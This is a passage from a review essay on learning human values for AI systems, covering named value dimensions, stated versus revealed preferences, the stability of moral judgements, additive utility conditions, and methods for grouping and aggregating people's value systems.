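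*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for named dimensions. A language model writes reasons for choosing each of two options and condenses many of these reasons into named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. The model then compares options on each dimension, and the method fits a Bradley-Terry score to its answers. The method later learns a particular person's preferences from ten named dimensions instead of the 4,096 unnamed numbers that represent each option.

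In two pre-registered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the named dimensions improved predictions of held-out choices. They also predicted them better than random combinations of the unnamed numbers did, so the benefit did not come merely from having fewer numbers to fit. Letting participants see and correct what the program had inferred from a choice improved the predictions further.

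Names can improve accuracy in this way because each person makes few choices, while any two options differ in thousands of respects. Restricting the program to plausible reasons keeps it from attributing a choice to an accidental difference. This advantage should shrink as data accumulates, and Findeis and colleagues accept that a reward model trained on extensive data might outperform their principles. The train study had only nine choices per person, so labels should help predict new choices there, but its in-sample figures cannot show whether they did.

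### Is accuracy enough?

A defender of imitation can reply that passengers want the right train, and that few will ever look at the weights a model gives to comfort or other values. If a model without labels picks the right train more often, each extra mistake the labels cause wastes someone's time or money. If the gap of 16 points held up on new choices, this would be a strong argument for leaving the labels out of a train app.

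Predictive accuracy is a less convincing measure where people's past choices are a poor guide to what the system should do. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders, networks that split a text's internal representation into separate features, to find describable patterns in preference data. They found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbot replies, tend to vote against refusals and often in favour of toxic content. A model that predicted these votes perfectly would have learned the same tendency. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance. They could not have identified those examples from an accuracy score alone.

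Defenders of imitation can reasonably reply that developers can train the most accurate model they can, then look for its faults and name them afterwards. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this for reward models. It describes in words why a model scored one reply above another, then edits replies to add or remove the property it named and checks whether the score rises or falls accordingly. Because it does not need a fixed list of attributes, it can find properties that nobody thought to list.

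This may well be better than built-in labels for finding faults. But an explanation found afterwards may cover only part of what drives the scores, and it does not give a passenger a comfort weight she can change. A model with built-in labels does, provided the labels are sound. To test them with the same kind of edit, a researcher could raise one train's fare, leave its changes and headway alone, and see whether its comfort score moves. If it does, the function is measuring something besides comfort, even if its coherence is 1.

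## Whether stated comparisons express what people value

Even a comfort function that responds only to comfort will mislead if people's answers don't match what they care about. A traveller may say she would take the greener train and then book the cheaper one. Economists call preferences inferred from hypothetical questions *stated preferences*, and those inferred from actual choices *revealed preferences*. The Swiss train-route study used stated preferences, since nobody had to pay for the train they picked, while the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' logs contain revealed preferences.

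Neither stated nor revealed preferences necessarily reflect what a person values. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) contrasts revealed preferences with *ideal preferences*, the desires people would have if they were rational and informed. Someone who drives because she has never heard of a new bus line reveals a preference for driving, but might prefer the bus if she knew about it. A survey can describe the bus line before asking which she prefers.

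### Hypothetical answers and real payments

Economists measure how far answers depart from conduct by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the money is real. They call the difference *hypothetical bias*. People usually overstate what they would pay, but the size of the bias varies a great deal. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* pools 462 observations from 87 valuation studies and finds that people overstate their payments by a factor of two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* covers 159 comparisons from 50 papers and finds an average ratio of stated to real payments of 3.2. For consumer goods, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* reports an average bias of only 21%. A few extreme cases can also pull an average up, and the median ratio across 83 observations from another 28 studies was 1.35.

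Schmidt and Bijmolt find a larger bias for expensive products and specialty goods. People may answer more accurately about things they buy regularly, such as train tickets, than about things they don't, such as cleaner air. It is less clear whether comparisons reduce the bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt find that indirect methods of measuring willingness to pay overstate it more than direct questions do, but other pooled results suggest that choice-based questions reduce the bias.

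Exaggeration distorts a value model when it affects one value more than another. Suppose a traveller really weights efficiency four times as heavily as sustainability, which makes route 1 better for her. If her answers exaggerate her concern for sustainability by a factor of two, the program learns that she weights efficiency only twice as heavily and recommends route 2. If she exaggerated both values by the same factor, the recommendation would still be right.

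In transport, hypothetical choices can also understate what people value. In 2005, David Brownstone and Kenneth Small compared estimates from two toll-road projects in southern California. Commuters' real choices implied that they valued an hour saved at $20 to $40, while hypothetical choices implied less than half as much. Analysts therefore cannot correct survey answers by applying a standard discount.

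Two energy surveys suggest that stated preferences are less reliable about cost, which is easy to neglect when respondents don't have to pay for what they choose. In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025), people stated their priorities and designed an energy system with sliders that allowed only feasible combinations. On average, those who named a priority chose designs that did better on it, except when the priority was the price of heat. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) reports that respondents to a survey on the heat transition relied heavily on ideals such as freedom of choice or togetherness, which seemed to outweigh their concerns about cost.

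### The same question on another day

An answer is also weak evidence of what someone values if they would answer differently tomorrow. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, dependents and time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs, three meant to be easy and three meant to be controversial, appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

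A person's stability on a pair is the share of her answers that favour the patient she chose more often, so it cannot fall below 50%. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% on the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% on the controversial ones, which means people departed from their usual answer in 12% to 14% of controversial cases. The abstract gives 10% to 18% across both studies, a wider range than the results for individual pairs support. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

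These figures understate how often answers from two occasions differ. Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, but her answers differ in 16 of the 45 possible pairings, or 36%. For the least stable pair in the second study, the published average and spread imply that two answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of the inconsistent answers. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one pair. Their choices also varied more when a Bradley-Terry model of those choices gave the two patients similar scores, as the model predicts. Asking the close questions several times would reduce this noise.

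But people's utilities might also change. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two linear models of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average. Models of invented participants who always followed the same list of rules agreed on only 89%, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. Small samples could explain most of the disagreement between sessions, leaving roughly 7 percentage points for real changes in how people decided. This estimate is rough because people may not decide by such rules.

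Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with more than 1,400 participants and analysed 404 who completed at least three of five sessions. Those 404 may have been unusually conscientious. On average, they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a neural Bradley-Terry model to each person. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and session-by-session models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. Some of these errors are unavoidable. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 14% of the time.

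Deciding which answers should count is harder. The people with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their later answers are better than their earlier ones if they had worked out what mattered to them, but worse if they had become tired. The researchers conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell which happened, and that people would have to give their reasons.

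### What people say about their reasons

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about kidney allocation. Each person said which features should matter, chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained the choices aloud. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone, and the interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

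Half the interviewees used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. One considered whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. A linear utility function would misrepresent this view by counting a second dependent as much as the first. Some counted time on the waiting list only when it reached about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others said dependents matter only if the patient is young, so the importance of one feature depends on another.

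A neural network can represent these patterns, so they are evidence against linear functions of the patients' features, not against learning from comparisons. A rule that is harder to model came from an interviewee who looked first at years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose that "close" means within five years, and that one patient would gain 10 years and has two dependents, a second would gain 13 and has one, and a third would gain 16 and has none. The rule favours the first patient over the second and the second over the third, because the years are close and the dependents decide. But it favours the third over the first, because a difference of six years is not close. Someone who applies this rule without mistakes therefore has circular preferences, which no utility function can match. Given one answer on each pair, a Bradley-Terry model would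 treat all three patients as equally good.

Four interviewees changed an opinion while discussing it, and six were unsure of their judgements. Some wanted more information about the patients. If people guess the missing details differently on different days, their answers can change even though their values do not.

The interviews also partly support fitted utilities. Many people said that weighing the features best described their approach but could not give precise weights, which a program could estimate from their choices. Explanations are also imperfect evidence, since people may construct them after choosing, and many interviewees confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend.

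### Choices that conflict with their explanations

In the 2020 Dutch energy consultation, 1,376 residents each divided 100 points among six policy options. Of these, 876 also explained at least one choice in writing, so the consultation collected reasons on a larger scale than the interviews did. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses the point allocations and written reasons to estimate how each person ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

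Their simplest method uses only the choices. A table lists which values are relevant to each option, and each value receives the points a person gave to the options it is relevant to. The table lists cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six options, so this method ranks it first or joint first for everyone. It also lists all five values as relevant to the two most popular options, so the points given to those options, about half of the total, add the same amount to every value and cannot affect the ranking.

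When a choice conflicts with its explanation, the combined method prioritises the explanation. Suppose someone gives 60 points to residents organising their own energy and 40 to leaving the matter to the market. The table gives 100 points each to cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation, and 60 each to nature and self-determination. But she explains her first choice only by citing self-determination. The program then assumes that the three higher-ranked values were not relevant to that choice and deducts that choice's 60 points from each, leaving them with 40. Self-determination now ties with nature for first place and is ranked above it because she mentioned it.

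Two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where they agreed, the method that combined choices and explanations matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as the method using choices alone. This supports collecting explanations, but a method that used only the explanations did about as well as the combined one. Because the evaluators had read the explanations, the test favours methods that rely on them. The evaluators agreed on 122 of the 269 comparisons that both judged, or 45%, so even informed readers often cannot tell what a participant values.

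Liscio and colleagues also proposed resolving conflicts by asking the participants. A program would select the people whose choices and explanations implied the most different rankings, so that they could check its interpretation of their explanations. In the test, this showed no substantial gain over choosing people at random or choosing the texts where the program's interpretation was least certain. This is probably because conflict was normal, with the two rankings 8 points apart on average on a scale where a complete reversal counts as 20.

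However, the test was a simulation that used labels annotators had already attached to the texts, so no participant answered new questions. It therefore cannot show whether people would reconsider their choices after seeing a conflict, which may be the main benefit of asking them. Reliable estimates also matter for later research. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), for example, uses value systems estimated from this consultation to look for agreements among citizens.

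### When the model of the answerer is wrong

Even honest and stable answers can mislead a program that has the wrong model of how people arrive at them. The usual model assumes that people judge a trajectory by its total reward. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions were, as measured by *regret*. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a complete trajectory is the highest total reward available from its starting point minus the total achieved.

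Suppose one driver starts in a traffic jam and earns a total reward of −5, the best possible from there. Another starts on an open road and takes a wrong turn, scoring −4 when −2 was possible. If people judge by total reward, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 27% chance that they prefer the first trip. If they judge by regret, the gap between a trip's total and the best possible from its start, the chance is 88%, because regret is 0 for the first trip and 2 for the second. If people judge by regret but a program assumes they judge by total reward, it may wrongly infer that they like traffic jams. In tests with human participants, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's answers better than total reward did.

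The two models agree when both trips have the same start and destination, because the best available total is then the same for both trips and cancels out. A survey about complete journeys between the same two cities therefore avoids any disagreement between the models. They can disagree when people compare short clips that begin in different situations, as in the robot and video game experiments by Christiano and colleagues.

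Answers coded as 0.5 are ambiguous in another way. The person may find the two options equally good or be unable to compare them, and a small improvement to one option can reveal which. Suppose someone cannot choose between a patient with young children and another who has waited seven years. If she finds their claims exactly equal, an extra month of life for the first patient should make her choose that patient. If she still cannot choose, she did not find them equal. When a program codes both answers as 0.5, fitting them pushes the two patients' estimated utilities toward equality both with and without the extra month, and so pushes the estimated value of the month toward zero.

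Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may be incomplete because some values are incommensurable, but their definitions still require every pair to be comparable. Liscio and colleagues make the same simplification when ranking values, because incomplete rankings are hard to combine fairly. In the kidney surveys, participants had to choose one of the two patients. Some of the instability may therefore come from people who found the patients incomparable and picked one arbitrarily.

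A system can pick either of two equally good options, but if the person cannot compare them, it may do better to give her more information or leave the decision to her. Surveys could easily add the answer "I cannot compare these", and the program could leave pairs with that answer out of the fit.

### Habit, constraint and error

Learning values from behaviour has much the same problem. A driver may take the highway out of habit, because she cannot afford the toll in the city centre, or because she wrongly believes the highway is faster. Li notes that people may also adapt their preferences to limited circumstances and seem content with an option only because nothing better was available.

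Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that more observation cannot separate values from mistakes, even if we favour simple explanations. Behaviour depends on what a person wants and on how she turns her wants into actions. Suppose the traveller always takes route 2. Three explanations fit every trip in the log: she prefers route 2 and chooses well, she prefers route 1 and always chooses the worst option, or she wants nothing and takes route 2 by reflex.

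Favouring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify what she values. Assuming that she always chooses the worst option is hardly more complicated than assuming that she chooses well, since it only reverses the sign of the reward and of the rule for choosing. The truth is probably messier than either. She may want to save time but overestimate the traffic in the centre and rarely check it. A realistic account of her biases takes longer to write down than one that treats every action as intended, so favouring simplicity makes it less likely to be chosen. Even when a person makes no mistakes, their choices leave parts of the reward function undetermined, and the difficulty of separating biases from values adds to that uncertainty.

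A program therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and it cannot learn all of them from behaviour. Liscio and colleagues take this criticism as a reason to use written motivations as well. The argument also applies to words, because answering a question is a kind of behaviour. A person who always reported the opposite of her preferences would give the same answers as an honest person with the opposite preferences. Still, it seems safer to assume that people usually answer a simple question sincerely than that they find nearly the best route through a city.

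### Are preferences the right target?

Some philosophers object that preferences are the wrong target, however well they are measured. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist view, that a system follows human values by following human preferences. According to Li, they propose instead that AI systems should be more like tools built for particular purposes, and should follow norms that suit those purposes and take account of everyone with a stake.

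Li adds that preferences can be superficial or fleeting, and that they belong to individuals, whereas a system in a hospital may have to follow the ethical norms of a profession. She also distinguishes *thin* concepts such as "good" from *thick* ones such as "cruel" or "honest", which describe as well as judge. A bare preference is thin because it includes no reason. In the kidney surveys, most respondents were not patients, and it is far from obvious that a patient's claim to a kidney should depend on what strangers prefer.

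Defenders of comparisons can reply that researchers can ask people to apply a standard rather than just state a preference, as in "Which policy is fairer?" The label on the resulting score then gives at least a brief reason for it. People who negotiate norms also need evidence of what others would accept, and comparisons can help provide it. The objection is therefore stronger against behaviour logs and overall choices than against questions about named values.

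Preferentists can also appeal to ideal preferences, counting only the answers that people would give after learning the facts and reflecting on them. But someone has to decide how much information and reflection is enough, which is itself a judgement about norms. Li warns that the alternative, asking communities to work out their own norms, puts the burden on them, and that the results may depend on whether they have the institutions to do it. The traveller's own preferences are probably close to the right target for a route planner, but the public's preferences can be at most one consideration among several in organ allocation.

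### Combining answers with behaviour

Answers and behaviour tend to go wrong in different ways, so each can help correct the other. Transport economists fit one model to both kinds of data. They typically assume that the same weights govern survey answers and real trips, but allow for a different amount of noise:

p(survey answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ × utility gap))

For real trips, μ is 1. If the program estimates a μ of 0.5 for the survey, then at a utility gap of 1, people choose the better route 73% of the time on the road but only 62% in the survey. The survey can separate values that usually go together on the road, such as saving time and saving fuel, while the logs show which routes people choose when they have to spend their own time and money.

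However, μ corrects only for noise. If people exaggerate their concern for sustainability in surveys, the program needs a separate correction for that value. It can learn this correction only from real choices in which sustainability varies independently of the other values.

Malayandi Palan and colleagues (2019) trained robots by using demonstrations to roughly estimate the reward function, then asking for comparisons to refine it. In simulations, this was significantly more efficient than using comparisons alone. In a user study, people rated the resulting robot as better at learning what they wanted than one trained by inverse reinforcement learning.

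Borja Ibarz and colleagues (2018) tried a similar combination on nine Atari games. Their system first imitated recorded human play, then practised with a reward function learned from comparisons of short clips. It beat imitation alone in seven games and achieved superhuman scores in two, without using the game's own score as a reward. But in most of the experiments, a program with access to the score made the comparisons. People's answers would be less reliable, and when those answers conflicted with the demonstrations, the researchers would have to decide which to trust.

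## Whether one weighted sum can represent a person or a society

Even honest answers and accurate logs can produce a poor model of someone if the program combines her values in the wrong way. Suppose three routes score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on efficiency and comfort. A traveller who hates to neglect either value judges each route by its lower score. The first two routes then score 0 and the third scores 0.4, so she takes the third. No weighted sum can reproduce her choice, because if efficiency has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the routes total w, 1 − w and 0.4, and at least one of the first two totals is always 0.5 or more.

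A learner can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the scores. Her answers about the separate values show only that the third route comes second on both. Scores of (0.6, 0.6) fit those answers just as well, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 then puts the third route first. Joint fitting can find such scores while coherence stays at 1. This is not possible if the scale of the scores is already fixed, as it is when the grounding comes from graded answers or a written formula.

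Even free rescoring fails when there are more routes to compare. Suppose efficiency and comfort can each be low or high. For this traveller, a route that is low on both is as good as one with high efficiency and low comfort, because the worse value is low in each case. But when comfort is high, she prefers high efficiency to low. A sum would have to give high and low efficiency the same score to match the first judgement and different scores to match the second.

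### When a sum exists

Debreu in 1960, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey in 1964, worked out conditions under which preferences have an additive utility, which is a sum of separate scores, one for each value. The main condition is *independence*. If two alternatives are equally good on some values, the choice between them must not depend on how good that shared level is. For example, a traveller who would pay five francs more to save ten minutes on a comfortable train must also be willing to pay it on an uncomfortable one.

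If at least three values matter to the person, independence is enough, given technical assumptions such as continuity. With two values, the theorem also needs a condition called double cancellation. Let a, b and c be travel times and x, y and z be fares. If she finds (a, y) at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) at least as good as (c, y), she must find (a, z) at least as good as (c, x). When the utilities are written as sums, this follows from adding the two inequalities, because the terms for b and y cancel.

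When the conditions hold, her choices determine the scores, except that we can choose a zero point for each value and one unit shared by all of them. The theorem has no separate weights, because multiplying a score by its weight gives another score.

A veto can break independence. Suppose a parent prefers faster routes but refuses any route past a building site, and does not care how fast the refused routes are. Speed then matters only on safe routes, which no weighted sum can express. If the parent still prefers the faster of two unsafe routes, a weighted sum with a large enough weight on safety can work, as in the delivery robot example.

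Such rules are not rare, and in the kidney interviews some people counted a patient's dependents only if the patient was young. A flexible score for a single value can include a threshold, such as ignoring waiting times below five years, but a sum of scores cannot make one value's importance depend on another.

### Why researchers keep the sum

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a value system in a way that allows any function to combine the scores, but they use only weighted sums to keep the result simple and interpretable. A weighted sum has one weight per value, and these weights describe the trade-offs for every pair of routes. If the function were arbitrary, the importance of comfort might differ from pair to pair, and there would be no single weight to read or correct.

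Weighted sums also suit decisions made in steps, because each step has one reward and standard planning methods apply. Suppose instead that a planner judges a trip by its worse-served value, and the trip has two stretches that score (1, 0) and (0, 1). The whole trip scores (1, 1), so its lower score is 1, but the lower score on each stretch is 0, and those add up to 0. The planner therefore can't score each stretch separately. It has to track each value's total so far, which makes planning harder.

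The weighted sum can be defended in the opening example if the traveller makes the trip every day. She can alternate between the first two routes and average 0.5 on both values, which beats the balanced route's 0.4 on both. A sum is therefore right to reject the balanced route if only her long-run average matters. This is a good argument for commuting, but it is much weaker for a single medical treatment, or if she wants every trip to be tolerable.

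### Changing the weights or the rule

Letting the weights depend on context makes the model more flexible. In the design by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, a person can have different weights on business and leisure trips. To learn such weights, the program needs data on the context of every choice. The researchers suggest using clusters of contexts or explicit rules to keep the link from context to weights readable.

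The balanced route, (0.4, 0.4), still loses in every context when the weights depend on context, because the model applies the same weights to all three routes within a context. Letting the weights depend on the route itself would solve the problem, but the model would then no longer be a weighted sum.

Value hierarchies rank values instead of setting an exchange rate between them. A strict hierarchy with efficiency first would choose the route scored (1, 0), so it is no better than a weighted sum for this traveller. Adding minimum levels helps, because if a route must score at least 0.3 on each value before anything else counts, only the balanced route qualifies. The parent's veto can also be expressed as a minimum level. But someone has to set these levels, and a route that scores 0.29 on one value is rejected however good it is otherwise.

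A non-linear rule can still be easy to interpret. One could add k times the score of the worse-served value to the average. The first two routes then score 0.5 and the balanced one scores 0.4 + 0.4k, so it wins if k is above 0.25. A reader can understand k as the person's aversion to neglecting a value. Replacing the sum with a neural network would cover many more preferences, but the result would be harder to interpret. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list non-linear and context-dependent value systems as future work. A rule with one extra parameter seems the natural place to start, since nine choices per person could hardly support a much more complex one.

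### One meaning or several

A model of a society needs a further assumption, because people may differ both in what they mean by a value and in how much they care about it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues let only the weights differ. They use the sociological idea of socialisation, by which a society passes on its values, to argue that its members learn roughly the same meanings but decide for themselves which values to endorse. They accept that this may not hold in multicultural societies.

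uHelp, the app for finding help with everyday tasks, shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose 100 people compare two plans for sharing out the work. Seventy call plan A fairer because people give as much help as they receive. The other 30 call plan B fairer because it divides the work evenly among the helpers. Any single fairness function disagrees with at least 30 of them, so coherence on this question cannot exceed 0.7.

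The effect on the weights is worse. Ben, one of the 30, cares only about fairness and chooses plan B. The learned fairness score favours plan A, and his weight on it cannot be negative. The program can reproduce his choice only by giving him a high weight on some other value that favours plan B, such as efficiency. The weights will then misrepresent him as caring about efficiency and hardly at all about fairness.

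An average coherence of 0.7 could mean that everyone gave some noisy answers or that a minority meant something else by the label. Computing coherence separately for each person or community would help distinguish the two. If two meanings emerge, the simplest remedy is to give each its own label, such as "reciprocity" and "equal workload", and give everyone a weight on both.

Lera-Leri and colleagues allow a value's meaning to differ between countries. They use the European Values Study, a large survey, to estimate how strongly an action promotes or demotes a value in each of 34 countries, on a scale from −1 to 1. For divorce and religiosity, the estimate is 0.53 in Denmark and −0.50 in Georgia, based on religious people's opinions on whether divorce can be justified. A religious Dane could accept divorce without thinking it makes anyone more religious, so the gap probably overstates the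 disagreement about meaning. It still suggests that a grounding learned in one country may not suit another.

### Sorting people into groups

If the meanings are shared, a program could learn separate weights for everyone, but a few choices per person leave those weights uncertain, and hundreds of sets of weights are a poor summary of a society. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead learn a few sets and assign each person to one. Their algorithm adapts expectation-maximisation, a standard method for finding hidden groups:

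1. Start with several sets of weights and a grounding.
2. Assign each person to the set that best reproduces her choices. If one set matches seven of Ann's nine choices and another matches five, she joins the first group.
3. Adjust each group's weights to fit its members' choices better, and adjust the shared grounding at the same time.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new weights.

This procedure can get stuck in a poor grouping, because a person moves only if another existing group already fits her better. The program therefore keeps several candidate solutions. Sometimes it picks one, randomly adds or removes a group, slightly changes the weights and networks, and trains it again.

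More groups can always fit the choices at least as well, so the researchers also measure how different the groups are. *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the value systems of the two most similar groups disagree, averaged over people. If three groups disagree with one another on 60%, 50% and 43% of comparisons, conciseness is 0.43. The name is a little misleading because the measure does not count the groups, though it tends to fall as groups are added, since two of them are then more likely to be similar.

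To choose the number of groups, the researchers maximise

conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

They call this the Dunn index, after a similar measure of how well clusters are separated. For the three groups of Swiss travellers, it was 0.429 / 0.155, or about 2.8. Two groups scored higher, but their representativeness was only 0.815, against 0.807 for a single group. The researchers therefore chose three, where the improvement was more noticeable. This choice is sensible, but the formula did not determine it. The formula also cannot be used to decide whether to divide people at all, because conciseness is undefined for a single group.

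The algorithm did not help determine the right number of groups. The researchers ran it with a maximum of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 or 12 groups, and it always used the maximum. They attribute this to the assignment step, which puts each person in whichever group fits best, however small the advantage. With 388 people and only nine choices each, a group with slightly different weights will nearly always fit somebody a little better by luck. Testing the groups on choices left out of training would show when extra groups had stopped capturing real differences.

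Training also rewards the program for making groups disagree. High conciseness is therefore partly a result of training, so it is weak evidence that the society itself is sharply divided.

### Groups of simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to sequential decisions in the 2026 study with Vamplew. The new algorithm still starts from a fixed set of comparisons. It then learns how to act for each group, shows people pairs of trajectories from its own attempts, and uses their answers to revise the rewards, weights and groups. Each person answers only for herself. With PbMORL, again the comparison method, the question can be which trajectory is better under any given set of weights, and a real person may find that hard to answer.

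The researchers tested it on two simulated societies. One had 15 firefighters, three for each of five value systems, who weighed professionalism against proximity. The other had 28 drivers on a grid of roads, two for each of 14 value systems, who weighed achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps). Most of the trajectories came from nearly optimal behaviour and a fifth from random actions. Half of each person's initial comparisons served as a test set.

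The table gives averages over ten runs. "Fixed data" is the older method without new questions. The last column gives the maximum utility loss, which is the most that the groups' policies fall short of a reference set of good policies under any choice of weights.

| Society and method | Groups found | Representativeness | Conciseness | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, fixed data | 2 | 0.915 | 0.163 | 46.7 |
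| Firefighters, PbMORL | 2 to 4 | 0.922 | 0.067 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters, new method | 4 or 5 | 0.968 | 0.049 | 0.17 |
| Drivers, fixed data | 1 to 5 | 0.771 | 0.051 | 18.6 |
| Drivers, PbMORL | 5 to 9 | 0.890 | 0.031 | 1.78 |
| Drivers, new method | 4 to 6 | 0.908 | 0.044 | 1.52 |

In the first row, the program trained on fixed data predicted over 91% of the firefighters' test comparisons but learned rewards that produced useless behaviour. Collecting new comparisons during training is meant to prevent this, and it largely did so here.

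The new method clearly outperforms PbMORL for the firefighters, but for the drivers the difference in utility loss is small compared with the variation between runs. On average, only 47% of the new method's firefighter groups had a policy exactly on the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that cannot improve on one value without doing worse on another. In some runs, two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy.

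The new method could use up to 10 groups for the firefighters and 15 for the drivers, but it used fewer. One likely reason is a new rule that merges two groups if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value. For example, it would merge groups with weights of (0.70, 0.30) and (0.66, 0.34).

The researchers also changed the ratio for judging a grouping. They now minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

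They add 1 to conciseness because it is often close to 0 and because they want representativeness to count for more. By the averages in the table, the older ratio is about 1.9 for the firefighters with fixed data and 1.5 with the new method, so it would favour the two groups with useless policies. The new ratio favours the new method. Neither ratio measures how well the policies work, so policies with a good score on either still need to be tested.

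The researchers built each society from policies that are each best for some set of weights, so no society could include someone like the traveller who wants a balanced route. The study shows that the method can recover societies built this way from a very large number of answers.

### One decision for everybody

A navigation system can give each group its own route, but a town has only one energy policy. If people share a grounding, the simplest approach is to add up their utilities. The sum over people is

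W_1 · G + W_2 · G + … = (W_1 + W_2 + …) · G

where W_j is person j's list of weights and G is the list of scores. This gives the same ranking as one person with everybody's average weights. One weighted sum can thus represent a society exactly, if the aim is the highest total utility and a unit of utility means the same for everyone. It does not represent the disagreement. If half the people care only about efficiency and half only about comfort, the average person cares equally about both, and nobody is like her.

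Lera-Leri and colleagues make the choice of average explicit. They look for the compromise x that minimises

(Σ_i |x_i − x|^p)^(1/p)

where x_i is person i's position, and each person can also have a weight for social influence. Fitting x in this way is called *lp-regression*. Suppose five people's weights on comfort are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. With p = 1, the best compromise is the median, 0.2, which largely ignores the outlier. With p = 2 it is the mean, 0.34. As p grows, only the largest disagreement counts, and the compromise approaches 0.5, halfway between the two extremes. The researchers call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian.

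They tried this on 795 value systems from the Dutch energy consultation. With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness came first alone. With p = ∞, all five values tied in third place, the middle of the ranking, so the egalitarian compromise gave the policymakers no guidance about priorities.

In the European data, the choice of p reversed the result. When countries counted in proportion to their population, the compromise favoured permissiveness over religiosity at p = 1 and p = 2, and the reverse from p = 3 upward. At p = ∞, population no longer matters, and the preference for religiosity is 0.58, halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22. It seems odd to call a result egalitarian when two countries out of 34 determine it. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the compromise changes with p before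 choosing a value, which at least makes the choice visible.

The method also averages the meanings of values, but this works less well. In the Dutch data, no majority considered any value relevant to any policy option. Therefore, no value is relevant to any option in the compromise at p = 1, and every combination of value and option scores 0.5 in the compromise at p = ∞. Similarly, averaging two cultures with opposite funeral dress codes implies that black clothes have nothing to do with respect, which is false in both cultures.

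MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training language models, also starts by sorting people into groups. It learns a reward for each group, then trains a single policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. Suppose the three pairs of scores from the opening example are rewards for two groups of people instead of scores on two values. Maximising the sum of the groups' rewards never selects the compromise (0.4, 0.4), but MaxMin does if it must pick one option. If it can randomise, it randomises between the other two options, which gives each group 0.5 on average.

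Protecting the worst-off group is attractive when everyone has to use the same system, but it requires a reward of 0.4 to mean the same thing for each group. Pairwise comparisons do not establish this, because the size of the fitted gap between two rewards depends on how consistently people answer. A group whose rewards are on a lower scale could always appear worst off and so determine the result.

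Personal embeddings avoid groups. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a network learns for each user, and the reward model takes it as an extra input. Sriyash Poddar and colleagues (2024) use a network that estimates the list from a few of the user's comparisons. Someone whose tastes lie between two groups can have a list between theirs, and the model need not combine named values in a sum. This is probably the better choice for a chatbot that only needs to please its user. However, the user cannot check or correct the numbers, and a town council could not use them to explain a decision.

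### Imitating people who differ

A model that imitates the traveller takes the balanced route because she does, whatever rule led her to it, and it would copy a veto in the same way. If the form of the model is the main worry, this is an advantage over any method that must specify how values combine.

Imitation can fail when the demonstrations come from different people. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a program that minimises the squared error in steering learns the average and drives straight into the obstacle. A program that learns probabilities can represent both choices, but if it chooses again at every moment, it may start to the left and then swerve right. Combining people's weights in a weighted sum at least never produces an option that nobody offered.

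The usual remedy, which resembles clustering, is to give each demonstration a hidden *style*, a variable that stays the same for the whole trip, and learn to drive differently for each style. InfoGAIL (Yunzhu Li, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon, 2017) adds such a variable to adversarial imitation and rewards the learner when its behaviour makes the style recognisable. In a driving simulator, it separated passing on the left from passing on the right without labels on the demonstrations.

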